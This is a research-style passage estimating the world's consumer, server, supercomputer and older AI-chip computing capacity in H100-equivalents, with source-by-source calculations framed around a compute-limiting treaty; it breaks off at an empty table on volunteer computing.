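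Phones also have slow memory. A phone that moves 60 gigabytes per second and has a 35-TOPS NPU must do nearly 600 operations on each byte to keep the NPU busy, twice as many as an H100 needs at 16 bits (author's calculation). A phone also has no fan, so under full load it slows down within minutes to avoid overheating. The NPU's rating therefore applies only to short bursts of work, and a training run lasts for weeks.

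### Totals at 16 bits

The table adds up the estimates for late 2026, leaving out NPUs and embedded chips. All figures are 16-bit peak rates in units of 10^21 FLOP/s (author's estimates).

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards and gaming laptops | 5.0 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| Consoles | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| PCs with integrated graphics | 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Phones | 1.8 | 4.8 | 22 |
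| Total | 9 | 19 | 50 |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 9 million | 19 million | 50 million |

These are the assumptions behind the low and high cases:

- **Graphics cards:** an average life of four or eight years and an average speed of 30 or 45 TFLOP/s. The low case leaves out gaming laptops, and the high case assumes one for every three cards.
- **Consoles:** a loss of 10% a year or none. The low case counts only the PS5, and the high case allows 10^21 FLOP/s for all other consoles.
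- **PCs with integrated graphics:** 0.8 or 1.3 billion machines at 1 or 5 TFLOP/s.
- **Phones:** an average life of three or six years and an average speed of 0.5 or 3 TFLOP/s.

As in AI Impacts' estimate, the low total uses the low value for every input and the high total uses the high value, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle. Phones account for nearly half of the gap between the two totals, mainly because their average speed is uncertain. Graphics cards and consoles, which are better suited to training, together have a central estimate of about 12 million H100-equivalents, with a range of roughly 7 to 22 million.

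At the central estimate, consumer hardware therefore has slightly more 16-bit peak speed than the January 2026 baseline of 15 million H100-equivalents in AI chips, but less than half of the 40 to 50 million extrapolated for the end of the year. Consumer sales are flat or falling, while AI chips are multiplying and taking a growing share of the memory that phones and PCs also need.

The central total can be roughly checked against AI Impacts' total for early 2023, which covers GPUs of every kind at 32 bits. Most consumer graphics units run about half as fast at 32 bits as at 16, so the central total would be about 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32 bits. AI Impacts' best guess was 4 × 10^21 and its high case 7.8 × 10^21. Reaching 9 × 10^21 from the best guess in a little over three and a half years would require growth of about 25% a year (author's calculation), which is plausible for a market in which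 each generation of chips is faster but the number sold has hardly grown.

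## Servers and cloud fleets: shipments, company disclosures and electricity

Phones, PCs and consoles outnumber servers by about eighty to one (author's calculation). But servers run day and night on fast networks, and a few companies own very large fleets of them. Nobody publishes a world count of general-purpose servers, meaning those without an AI accelerator. Estimates from shipments and from electricity use are both about 75 million, with a plausible range of 60 to 100 million. Cloud companies' disclosures are too sparse to give a total.

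### Shipments and the installed base

Manufacturers shipped 15.6 million servers worldwide in 2025, according to DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publication. That was 4.8% more than in 2024, which implies about 14.9 million shipped that year. Both totals include AI servers.

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), from the market research firm IDC, splits the second quarter's revenue into $87.4 billion for GPU servers, $27.5 billion for servers with other accelerators and $51.4 billion for general-purpose servers. The general-purpose servers sold for an average of nearly $13,000, so about 4.0 million of them shipped, up from 3.4 million a year earlier (author's calculations). The increase matches the 16.7% growth in units that IDC reports.

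Shipments of general-purpose servers therefore rose from about 13.5 million a year in mid-2025 to 16 million a year in mid-2026. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that shipments of all servers will rise by about 12% in 2026. IDC has also raised its forecast for general-purpose servers, because AI agents and inference create work for them too. Some of the new machines may not be running yet, since buyers are ordering early to avoid shortages and further price rises.

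Spending overstates this growth. Revenue from general-purpose servers rose by about 56% in the year to mid-2026, but most of that came from higher prices, largely for memory (author's calculation). Dividing spending by 2025 prices would overstate the number of new servers by a third.

The best published model for estimating servers in use from shipments covers the United States. It appears in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center. The model is a simpler version of the stock model for consumer devices, in which every server retires at the same age. For general-purpose servers, that age is 4.4 years up to 2019 and rises to 5.7 years by 2023. The model gives 30.9 million US servers in 2024, 4.2 million with accelerators and 26.7 million without.

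In 2018 the US had 16.3 million servers, almost all of them general-purpose. About half of the growth since then came from keeping machines longer and half from buying more each year (author's calculation).

About 74 million general-purpose servers are in use worldwide, assuming average shipments of 13 million a year and the same 5.7-year life. The shipment average is the author's assumption, set slightly below the 2025 rate because shipments were probably lower in earlier years. Scaling up from the US gives a similar estimate. The US received 5.9 million servers in 2024, about 40% of the world total, so the 30.9 million in use there imply about 78 million worldwide, or a little over 70 million without AI servers (author's calculation).

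### How long companies say their servers last

Companies spread the cost of a server over its "useful life", the number of years they expect to use it, which they must state in their accounts. The four largest US fleet owners have all lengthened this period since 2020.

| | Earlier life | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years until 2023 | 6 years from January 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment from January 2025 |
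| Microsoft | 3 years until mid-2020 | 4 years from July 2020, 6 from July 2022 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 3 years until 2020 | 4 years from January 2021, 6 by 2023 |
| Meta | 4 years until early 2022 | 4.5 and then 5 years during 2022, 5.5 for most servers from January 2025 |

The Amazon figures are from its annual report, as reproduced on edgar.tools. Data Center Frontier's *Sturdier Servers* covers the changes at Microsoft and Alphabet in 2020 and 2021, and TechRadar's *Some of the world's biggest cloud computing firms* covers Alphabet's move to a six-year server life. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, which quotes the company's filings, covers Microsoft's later change. For Meta, The Stack's *Meta extends server life again* covers the 2022 changes, and Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* covers the latest one.

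Microsoft now states a useful life of two to six years. In 2026 it also announced an increase from 15 to 25 years, but CFO Dive reports that this applies to data centers and office buildings, not servers.

These changes move profits by billions of dollars, so critics suspect the companies of choosing convenient numbers. Meta's latest extension alone cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. The investor Michael Burry has called the practice a fraud. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, disagrees, arguing that a useful life is each company's estimate of how long it will keep a machine, and two companies can have different plans for the same hardware. A company that overestimates also has to correct the estimate in its accounts later. Amazon, for example, took about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

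These accounting lives describe the first owner's plans, so estimates based on them are more likely to understate the number of servers in use than to overstate it. A server can keep running after its owner has fully written it off, and one that a cloud company sells may run for years under another owner. Each extra year of average life would add about 13 million servers to the world total (author's calculation), which would be about 65 million at five years and 91 million at seven.

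Amazon cited the pace of AI development when it returned to a five-year server life. Smith and colleagues now give accelerated servers a life of five years and ordinary ones 5.7. If a company states one life for all its servers, that figure can hide a shorter life for AI hardware and a longer one for everything else.

### What the cloud companies disclose

Company accounts give the value of servers but not their number. Meta's servers and network equipment had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025, up from $68.4 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). At IDC's average prices for mid-2025, that sum would buy 10 million general-purpose servers or about 800,000 GPU servers (author's calculation). The figure is a poor guide to the size of Meta's CPU fleet, because Meta doesn't report the two types of server separately and an unknown part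 of the money went on network equipment.

The most useful count is for Graviton, the Arm-based server CPU that Amazon designs. Amazon said in late 2023 that it had built more than two million of them. Depending on the generation, a Graviton of that period has a 32-bit peak of roughly 2.5 to 5 TFLOP/s, so two million have a combined peak of 5 to 10 exaFLOP/s (author's calculation from core counts and clock speeds). That is at most 2% of the world total estimated below. The two million includes chips that may no longer be running, and Amazon has certainly built many more since.

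Google and Microsoft also design Arm server processors. Cloud companies build these chips for their own data centers, so a count based on sales of Intel and AMD processors misses them. A count of server shipments includes them if the analysts know about the servers that use them.

### The electricity check

Another way to count general-purpose servers is by their electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Subtracting the electricity used by everything else in data centers, then dividing by the annual use of one general-purpose server, gives the number of these servers.

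Berkeley Lab's projections for 2030 imply that a conventional server will draw about 260 watts on average, or about 2.3 megawatt-hours a year (author's calculations). In the main scenario, US data centers use 649 TWh. AI servers account for 55% of that and for 84% of the electricity that goes to servers, which leaves about 68 TWh for 29.6 million conventional servers.

The rest of the calculation for 2024 is as follows.

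| | TWh |
|---|---|
| All data centers | 415 |
| Cooling and power losses (31%) | −129 |
| Network equipment (4.5%) | −19 |
| Storage (6%) | −25 |
| AI servers | −65 |
| General-purpose servers | 177 |

The shares for cooling and networks are Berkeley Lab's figures for the US in 2024, applied here to the world. The 6% for storage and the 65 TWh for AI servers are the author's assumptions. The AI figure starts from a US estimate. With the same shares, all US servers used about 112 TWh. General-purpose servers used about 61 TWh of that, at 260 watts each, which leaves 51 TWh for AI servers. The rest of the 65 TWh is for AI servers outside the US.

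Dividing 177 TWh by the yearly use of one server gives about 77 million general-purpose servers, very close to the estimate from shipments. The 2025 consumption figure gives the same number if AI servers accounted for all the growth in server electricity, and 87 million if they accounted for half (author's calculations).

The close match is partly luck, because the count depends on the assumed power per server. It would be about 100 million at 200 watts and about 58 million at 350 watts. The match is also partly circular. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's method is broadly consistent with their own, which multiplies an installed base of equipment by the power each device draws, so much of the world electricity total is also estimated from shipments rather than added up from meter readings. The comparison can reveal an error in the assumed power or lifetime, but if the shipment data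 left out a large group of servers, both estimates would probably omit it.

Electricity does have one advantage, which is that it depends only weakly on how hard the servers work. The Berkeley Lab model calculates a conventional server's average power as

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

with idle power at no less than 30% of the maximum. A server that is busy 20% of the time draws 44% of its maximum power, and one that is busy 40% of the time draws 58%. Doubling the work raises the electricity bill by only about a third (author's calculation). Company data centers run at the low end, with an assumed utilization that rises from 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030. A government that ran such servers flat out for training would more than double their power draw.

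### Converting servers into FLOP/s

A server's speed depends on its age and on who made its processors. Intel's main server chips have included AMX matrix units since 2023. AMD's server chips have no comparable unit, though recent ones run about twice as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. Most chips from before 2022 are no faster with 16-bit numbers.

An older server might have two 20-core Intel chips at 2.2 gigahertz. Each core can do 64 operations per cycle at 32 bits, for a server peak of 40 × 64 × 2.2 × 10^9, or about 5.6 TFLOP/s. A newer server with two 32-core chips at 2 gigahertz reaches 8 TFLOP/s at 32 bits. At 16 bits, its matrix units do 1,024 operations per core per cycle, for a peak of 131 TFLOP/s, about an eighth of an H100's.

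The table applies rounded figures of this kind to 75 million servers. The author estimated the split into three groups from a 5.7-year server life and the date AMX arrived.

| | Servers (millions) | 32-bit peak per server (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit peak per server (TFLOP/s) | 32-bit total (10^20 FLOP/s) | 16-bit total (10^20 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no matrix units | 30 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
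| Newer AMD and Arm | 25 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Intel with AMX | 20 | 8 | 130 | 1.6 | 26 |
| All | 75 | | | 5.6 | 32.5 |

At 16 bits, the servers total about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents. That is about a sixth of the central estimate for consumer hardware and about a fifth of the January 2026 baseline for AI chips. At 32 bits on ordinary circuits, the same servers equal about 8 million H100s.

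The AMX machines make up about a quarter of the servers but 80% of the 16-bit total. If only 10 million servers had AMX and the other 10 million had newer AMD or Arm chips, the total would fall by a third, to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cloud companies lower the total when they replace Intel servers with their own Arm machines.

In the low case, 60 million servers provide 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, assuming 10 million AMX machines at 100 TFLOP/s and an average of 8 TFLOP/s for the rest. In the high case, 100 million servers provide 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, assuming 30 million AMX machines at 200 TFLOP/s and an average of 15 TFLOP/s for the rest. These totals are equivalent to about 1.4 to 7 million H100s (author's estimates). All of these are peak rates, and the AMX rate is especially hard to reach.

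### The Chip Letter's guess

In 2023 The Chip Letter guessed that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and other public clouds had 30 million servers, each capable of 500 GFLOP/s at 64-bit precision. The server count is possible but looks high, because it would be 40% of today's world total and a larger share of the 2023 total, yet it excludes Meta's servers and all companies' private data centers.

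The guessed speed is much too low. Even the older server in the example above has a 64-bit peak of about 2.8 TFLOP/s, more than five times the guess. The guess may be a sustained rate, but the article compares the result with the peak rate of new H100s.

At 5 TFLOP/s each at 32 bits, 30 million servers would have 150 exaFLOP/s, compared with the article's 30 exaFLOP/s. That lowers the article's main comparison, the ratio of new H100s to existing cloud capacity, from the already corrected 1.1 to about 0.7 (author's calculation).

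### Where the count could be wrong

Private data centers are the hardest part of the stock to measure. Shipment trackers count the servers that banks, hospitals, universities and governments buy, but nobody tracks when these owners discard them. They have less reason than a cloud company to replace a working machine, so their servers may well last longer than 5.7 years on average. Counting more old machines would change the number of servers much more than the FLOP/s total, since ten million extra servers from before 2022 would raise the 16-bit total by about 1.5% (author's calculation).

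The trackers may also miss some servers made by Chinese manufacturers, although IDC does cover these companies. It puts server revenue in China at $26.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 16% of the world total, and ranks the Chinese maker IEIT Systems fifth among vendors. China's share of general-purpose units may be higher than its share of revenue, because expensive AI servers raise the US share of revenue. If Chinese buyers had a quarter of the world's general-purpose servers and the trackers missed one in five of those, the world count would be about 5% too low (author's calculation), a smaller error than the one from service lives.

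The distinction between AI servers and other servers is also imprecise. IDC counts a server as non-accelerated if its owner adds the accelerator after purchase, so some "general-purpose" machines contain GPUs. Every AI server also has CPUs, which the 75 million figure leaves out. Smith and colleagues report that recent forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, partly because analysts changed the unit they count in. But only about one in seven US servers was accelerated in 2024, so even a large error in the number of accelerated servers would change the general-purpose count only modestly.

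### Who owns the fleets

Ownership matters because a government could redirect a cloud company's servers by giving orders to that one company. Cloud operators already use software to assign work to machines, and can stop a customer's program and start another without anyone touching the hardware.

Sales figures suggest that a small group of buyers dominates, though they don't measure it well. In the second quarter of 2026, 53.9% of server revenue went to contract manufacturers that sell directly to large customers, mostly cloud companies, instead of through a brand such as Dell, down from 60.6% a year earlier. Much of Dell's growth also came from AI orders, so the fall doesn't mean that ownership is spreading to ordinary businesses. AI servers dominate revenue for both contract manufacturers and brands, so these shares don't apply directly to general-purpose machines.

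Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together owned $1.46 trillion of physical assets in mid-2026, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited in Singh's *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*. This total has the same problem, and it also includes land and buildings, including Amazon's warehouses.

General-purpose servers are probably less concentrated than AI chips, because many organizations still run their own. If the large cloud companies and Meta hold 40% of these servers, with the same mix of generations as the total stock, their CPUs have a peak performance of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits. A government would have to collect about 33 million gaming PCs of average speed to match that peak (author's calculations). Taking the servers would instead disrupt the shops, banks, hospitals and public agencies whose systems run on them.

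## Supercomputer lists and chip-sales accounts

The estimates for servers and consumer devices rely on market totals and assumed speeds. Two other sources are more exact but cover less. The TOP500 list gives a measured speed for each of 500 supercomputers, and Epoch AI uses its accounts of chip sales to estimate how many AI chips of each model exist. Some chips appear in both, so adding the two would count those chips twice.

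### What the TOP500 list measures

To enter the list, a machine's owner submits a score on the 64-bit Linpack test. The test solves a system of equations with n unknowns, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Owners choose n and usually pick the largest problem that fits in memory, because the chips then spend more of their time multiplying. With 20 million unknowns, the equations fill 3.2 petabytes of memory, and the fastest machine on the list would need about 40 minutes to solve them (author's calculation).

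The scores of all 500 machines add up as follows.

| List | Total (exaFLOP/s, 64-bit Linpack) |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 5.2 |
| June 2024 | 8.2 |
| November 2025 | 15.0 |
| June 2026 | 18.7 |
| November 2026 | 19.6 |

The 2024 and 2025 totals come from Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), the June 2026 total from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the latest from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The total has grown by an average of about 47% a year since June 2023 (author's calculation). The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown faster, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

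Four H100 systems on the June 2026 list have Linpack scores of 39 to 48 TFLOP/s per chip, estimated from their core counts. At that rate, roughly 450,000 H100s would match the combined Linpack performance of the whole November list. That is about 3% of the January 2026 baseline of 15 million H100-equivalents (author's calculations).

### Who is missing

Submitting a score to the list is voluntary. The Next Platform (2025) reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycott the list, though some of them run the test when they set up a machine.

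A single submission in June 2026 showed how much the list can miss. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, entered the list for the first time, in first place, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. It accounted for nearly 60% of the rise in the list's total since November 2025 (author's calculation). In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported. The number of Chinese systems fell from 30 in June (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026) to 18 in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). Part of the fall may be due to the entry threshold, which rose from 2.66 to 2.86 petaFLOP/s over the same period.

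Most company clusters are missing from the Top500 too. Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a cloud company, and its core count implies 14,400 H100s (author's calculation). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) puts the two largest AI data centers, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, at a combined 2.1 million H100-equivalents, citing Epoch AI data. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware attributes this to AI data centers, which take most new hardware and don't submit scores.

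The companies also have less to gain from the ranking than they once did, because the newest AI chips are slow at 64-bit arithmetic. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan has about 4,100 Nvidia B200 chips, the generation after the H100, and scores 33 TFLOP/s per chip on Linpack, less than an H100 (author's calculation from its core count). A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. A company that replaced its H100s with the same number of B200s would move down the list while its capacity for training AI more than doubled.

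### Separating AI chips from the rest

Many machines on the TOP500 list contain chips that Epoch AI has already counted. NVIDIA says its GPUs were in 238 of the 500 systems in June 2026. The list includes 107 systems with Hopper chips, such as the H100, and 62 with older Ampere chips, such as the A100.

The top ten account for half of the list's total performance, and their order didn't change between June and November. They divide like this (author's sums):

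| Type of chip | Machines | Total (exaFLOP/s, 64-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI chips (H100, GH200, AMD MI300A) | El Capitan, JUPITER, HPC7, Eagle, Alps | 4.4 |
| Other accelerators (AMD MI250X, Intel GPU Max) | Frontier, Aurora, HPC6 | 2.8 |
| CPUs only | LineShine, Fugaku | 2.6 |

Epoch AI's sales data probably include nearly all the chips in the first row. They leave out most or all of the second row, because Epoch AI starts its AMD data in 2024, after Frontier was built, and doesn't track Intel's accelerators.

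Further down the list, 207 machines have no accelerators. Assuming these average 5 petaFLOP/s, CPU-only machines make up a little under a fifth of the list's performance, and LineShine supplies 60% of that share (author's calculation). Most of the smaller machines use ordinary Intel or AMD server chips, so the estimate of 75 million general-purpose servers already includes them. LineShine and Fugaku use custom processors, so server shipment figures may not include them.

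A Linpack score is a poor guide to how fast these machines could train a neural network. A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, is a better guide. It does most of the arithmetic at low precision, then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. On this test LineShine reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s, the same as Germany's JUPITER to three digits. The Next Platform explains that the list counts each processing block of a GPU as a core. JUPITER's core count therefore implies 23,536 GH200 chips, each with one Hopper GPU (author's calculation). LineShine reaches the same score with 45,360 CPUs and no accelerators.

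JUPITER averages 337 TFLOP/s per chip on the benchmark, about a third of the H100's 16-bit peak. Japan's ABCI 3.0, which uses H200s, gets up to 711, possibly because it used 8-bit arithmetic for its better result. At these per-chip rates, LineShine is equivalent to between 11,000 and 24,000 H100s. All the large machines outside Epoch AI's count (Aurora, Frontier, LineShine, HPC6, Finland's LUMI and Fugaku) are together equivalent to between 55,000 and 117,000, if HPC6, which has no published result, performs like Frontier (author's calculations).

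These supercomputers total roughly 0.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, only about half a percent of the 19 million estimated for consumer devices. But they are easier to use for training than almost any other hardware outside the AI industry, because each has a fast internal network and one owner, usually a government.

### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish the number of chips it sells. It does publish its revenue, and Epoch AI works back from that:

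units of a model = revenue from AI computing × the model's share ÷ its average price

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from Nvidia's computing revenue, which Nvidia reports separately from networking revenue. It subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services and divides the rest among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's managers tell investors each quarter. It takes chip prices from press reports and analysts. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, for example, computing revenue was $38.9 billion. If H100s brought in 80% of that and cost about $30,700 each, Nvidia sold roughly a million of them (author's calculation).

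Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. These errors are small for an estimate of this kind. Because they are in opposite directions, the model may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell.

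This sales account starts in 2022, so it misses the V100 and the first A100s. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI goes back further and estimates the stock of Nvidia data-center chips up to the end of 2024. It uses a database of AI clusters to see which chips came into service each quarter. Those clusters account for only about 20% of Nvidia's sales, so Epoch AI scales them up to match Nvidia's revenue and assumes that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips.

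The analysis estimates the stock at 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10^21. The stock divides as follows (H100-equivalents are the author's calculation).

| Generation | Main chip | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 3.0 million | 77% |
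| Ampere | A100 | 8.2 × 10^20 | 830,000 | 21% |
| Volta | V100 | 8.1 × 10^19 | 82,000 | 2% |
| Pascal | P100 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 2,200 | under 0.1% |

The stock has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI finds that a generation falls below half of total capacity about four years after its introduction. Volta reached that point in the second quarter of 2021 and Ampere in the first quarter of 2024. Nvidia is still selling the generation in volume for most of those four years. Once sales stop, growth at this rate halves a generation's share in ten months (author's calculation).

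### How many chips have failed

Reported GPU failure rates differ widely. Epoch AI cites an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU on the Titan supercomputer. It calculates about nine years from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days. Many of those failures were not permanent, so both figures understate how long chips last. Epoch AI assumes an average lifespan of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

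A short formula gives the effect on a growing stock. If capacity grows at a continuous rate g and lifespans are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

share of installed capacity that has failed = exp(−gμ + g²σ²/2)

Growth of 2.3-fold a year means g = 0.83. The failed share is then about 3% for an average life of five years and 18% for three years (author's calculation). The 18% figure fits Epoch AI's test, in which assuming a three-year life lowered the rounded total from 4 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

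Failures matter more for old chips, since nobody is adding new ones. The figures by generation also seem to leave failures out. The figure for Pascal chips stays at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s from late 2018 to the end of 2024, though about nine in ten of the chips would have failed by then under Epoch AI's assumptions (author's calculation). Any estimate of what remains today needs to account for failures separately.

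### What remains of the older chips

The two accounts also disagree on how many A100s Nvidia sold. The stock analysis implies about 2.8 million at the peak. The sales account shows about 1 million for 2022 and 2023, which comes to about 1.7 million when added to the stock analysis's 0.7 million for earlier years (author's calculations).

Different price assumptions probably explain most of the difference. The stock analysis assumes that a chip's price falls by 30% a year after launch, so the same revenue implies more chips. It adds about 1.7 million A100s to the stock during 2022. Even if all of Nvidia's computing revenue in the fiscal year to January 2023, $11.3 billion, had come from these chips, they would have sold for less than $7,000 each (author's calculation). The sales account uses a price of $10,000 to $15,000, based on press reports from 2023. Its lower count is therefore more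 believable.

The table estimates what was still working in late 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents at 16 bits (author's estimates).

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and its Chinese version, the A800 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| V100 and older Nvidia chips | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Google's TPUs from before 2023 and other makers' older chips | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

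For the A100, the low case applies Epoch AI's five-year average life to 1.7 million chips, which leaves 54% of them. The central case instead applies the 4% annual loss used for consoles, which leaves 82%. The high case applies the same annual loss to a larger count of 2.8 million chips.

The last row has the weakest support. Its low case uses AI Impacts' best guess for Google's TPUs in early 2023. Epoch AI says that TPUs may provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips, and the high case assumes that this was true of older TPUs. The central figure is an assumed value between the two.

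Many A100s are still in use. Sixty-two machines on the June 2026 TOP500 list used Ampere chips, and one of them, Italy's Leonardo, has nearly 14,000 (author's calculation from its core count). Others have passed to second owners. Epoch AI gives the example of data centers selling their GPUs after three years, in which case second-hand chips would make up less than a twelfth of total capacity.

### Whether an agreement would cover them

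Under the model treaty's definition, the A100 is an AI chip because Nvidia designed it primarily for AI. The V100's status is less clear. It is a GPU, and the definition includes GPUs, but Nvidia also sold it for scientific simulation. Neither chip is exempt for being old or slow, since the limit applies to clusters and enough slow chips can reach 16 H100-equivalents.

A cluster exceeds that limit with 51 A100s or 127 V100s, measured at peak 16-bit rates. MIRI's newer memory criterion, more than 1,280 gigabytes, is much stricter for old hardware. A cluster meets it with only 17 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 41 V100s with 32 gigabytes each (author's calculations). Older chips lag newer ones more in speed than in memory, so a memory limit covers smaller clusters of them.

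Other drafters could exclude older chips from an agreement. A minimum speed for each chip would be simpler to enforce than a cluster limit, and setting it at half an H100 would exempt every A100 and V100, however many an owner connected. Excluding old chips would also be practical because a second-hand A100 may have no sales record that a government could obtain. But a state that wanted to break the agreement would then have a legal supply of chips built for AI.

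The treaty is unclear about whether it covers supercomputers without AI chips. In its examples, every supercomputer is a covered cluster, but its definition of an AI chip doesn't obviously include LineShine's CPUs. The annex meant to settle the wording would have to resolve this.

The table below shows how the total for other hardware changes with the choice of boundary. Totals are central estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, and the right-hand column excludes consumer devices (author's calculations).

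| What counts as an AI chip | All other hardware | In data centers only |
|---|---|---|
| Every data-center accelerator, old or new | 22 | 3.4 |
| Only the H100 generation and later | 23 | 4.1 |
| Only chips newer than the H100 and H200 | 27 | 8.4 |

Reclassifying the V100, the A100 and similar chips raises the overall total by only 3% but the data-center part by a fifth. The last row uses Epoch AI's count of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold outside China by October 2025. This row is hypothetical, since an agreement that measures clusters in H100s is unlikely to exempt the H100. But the H100, which first shipped in late 2022, has now reached the age at which Volta and Ampere fell below half of Nvidia's total capacity.

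Any chips that move into the "other" column also have to come out of the AI total, including the A100s and A800s in the January baseline.

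## What has been achieved by pooling scattered machines

The central estimate for consumer hardware, 19 million H100-equivalents, adds up the peak speeds of separate devices but doesn't show how many could work on one job. The best evidence on that comes from volunteer computing, in which people lend idle machines to scientists, and from AI training runs whose participants connect over the internet. Volunteers have never supplied more than about a quarter of a percent of the combined speed of consumer hardware. The largest internet training run documented by March 2026 used about a thousandth as much computation as training Grok 4.

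### Folding@home in 2020

Folding@home has used volunteers' computers to simulate protein movements since 2000. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the project turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months.

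The speeds published for that spring range from 0.77 to 2.4 exaFLOP/s, because the project counted both its machines and their operations in different ways. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the project's table for 25 March, which lists 435,563 GPUs and 4.63 million CPU cores and gives their speed as 0.77 exaFLOP/s in "native" operations and 1.55 in "x86" operations. Native operations are the steps a chip actually performs. A GPU can compute a sine or an exponential in fewer steps than an ordinary PC processor, which uses the x86 instruction set. To make different chips comparable, Folding@home's x86 

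count uses the number of steps the PC processor would have needed. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) reproduces the project's 13 April announcement of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s.

The March table includes every machine that had returned a result in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since stopped contributing. Zimmerman and colleagues used a three-day window and estimated the peak at 1.01 exaFLOP/s in x86 operations, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores. That peak is about 0.53 exaFLOP/s in native operations (author's calculation).

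All of these speeds are estimates rather than measurements. Zimmerman and colleagues multiplied the number of devices by an assumed rate of 1.67 native TFLOP/s per GPU. A good gaming card from 2014 could reach three times that, so the real peak may well have been higher. The March table matches what the same assumed rates would give to within 3% (author's calculation).

After the surge, the project's computing power fell to 0.22 exaFLOP/s by early 2021, according to *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (Hofmann, 2021).

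### BOINC

Most other volunteer projects run on BOINC, free software from the University of California, Berkeley. On 16 November 2021, BOINC had 136,341 active computers and a throughput of 20.2 petaFLOP/s, according to Wikipedia's *Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing*, though these totals may have changed since. Two projects with more recent figures are small. GPUGRID's *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026) lists 1,754 active computers. BOINC Projects' *BOINC Central* lists 1,139 computers and 5.7 teraFLOP/s for February 2026, about half the 32-bit peak of one PlayStation 5 (author's calculation).

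Unlike Folding@home, BOINC bases its total on completed work. It counts every 200 million credits that projects award per day for this work as one petaFLOP/s, so the total is only as accurate as the projects' awards.

Participation has fallen sharply, but faster hardware has largely made up for it. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) reports that BOINC had 858,000 active computers and 22.6 petaFLOP/s in 2018. By late 2021 it had lost five-sixths of its machines but only a tenth of its speed. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien technology, went from 350,000 active computers in 2006 to 140,000 in 2020 while its throughput rose sixfold, according to *SETI@home* (2025).

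### The share of consumer hardware

The next table compares these speeds with the total 32-bit peak of consumer hardware at the time, because Folding@home computes mostly in 32-bit arithmetic. The hardware totals start from AI Impacts' best guess of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for early 2023 and project it backward, assuming annual growth of 25% to 66%, the two rates that earlier estimates suggest. The author calculated all the shares.

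| | Throughput (exaFLOP/s) | Consumer stock (exaFLOP/s) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
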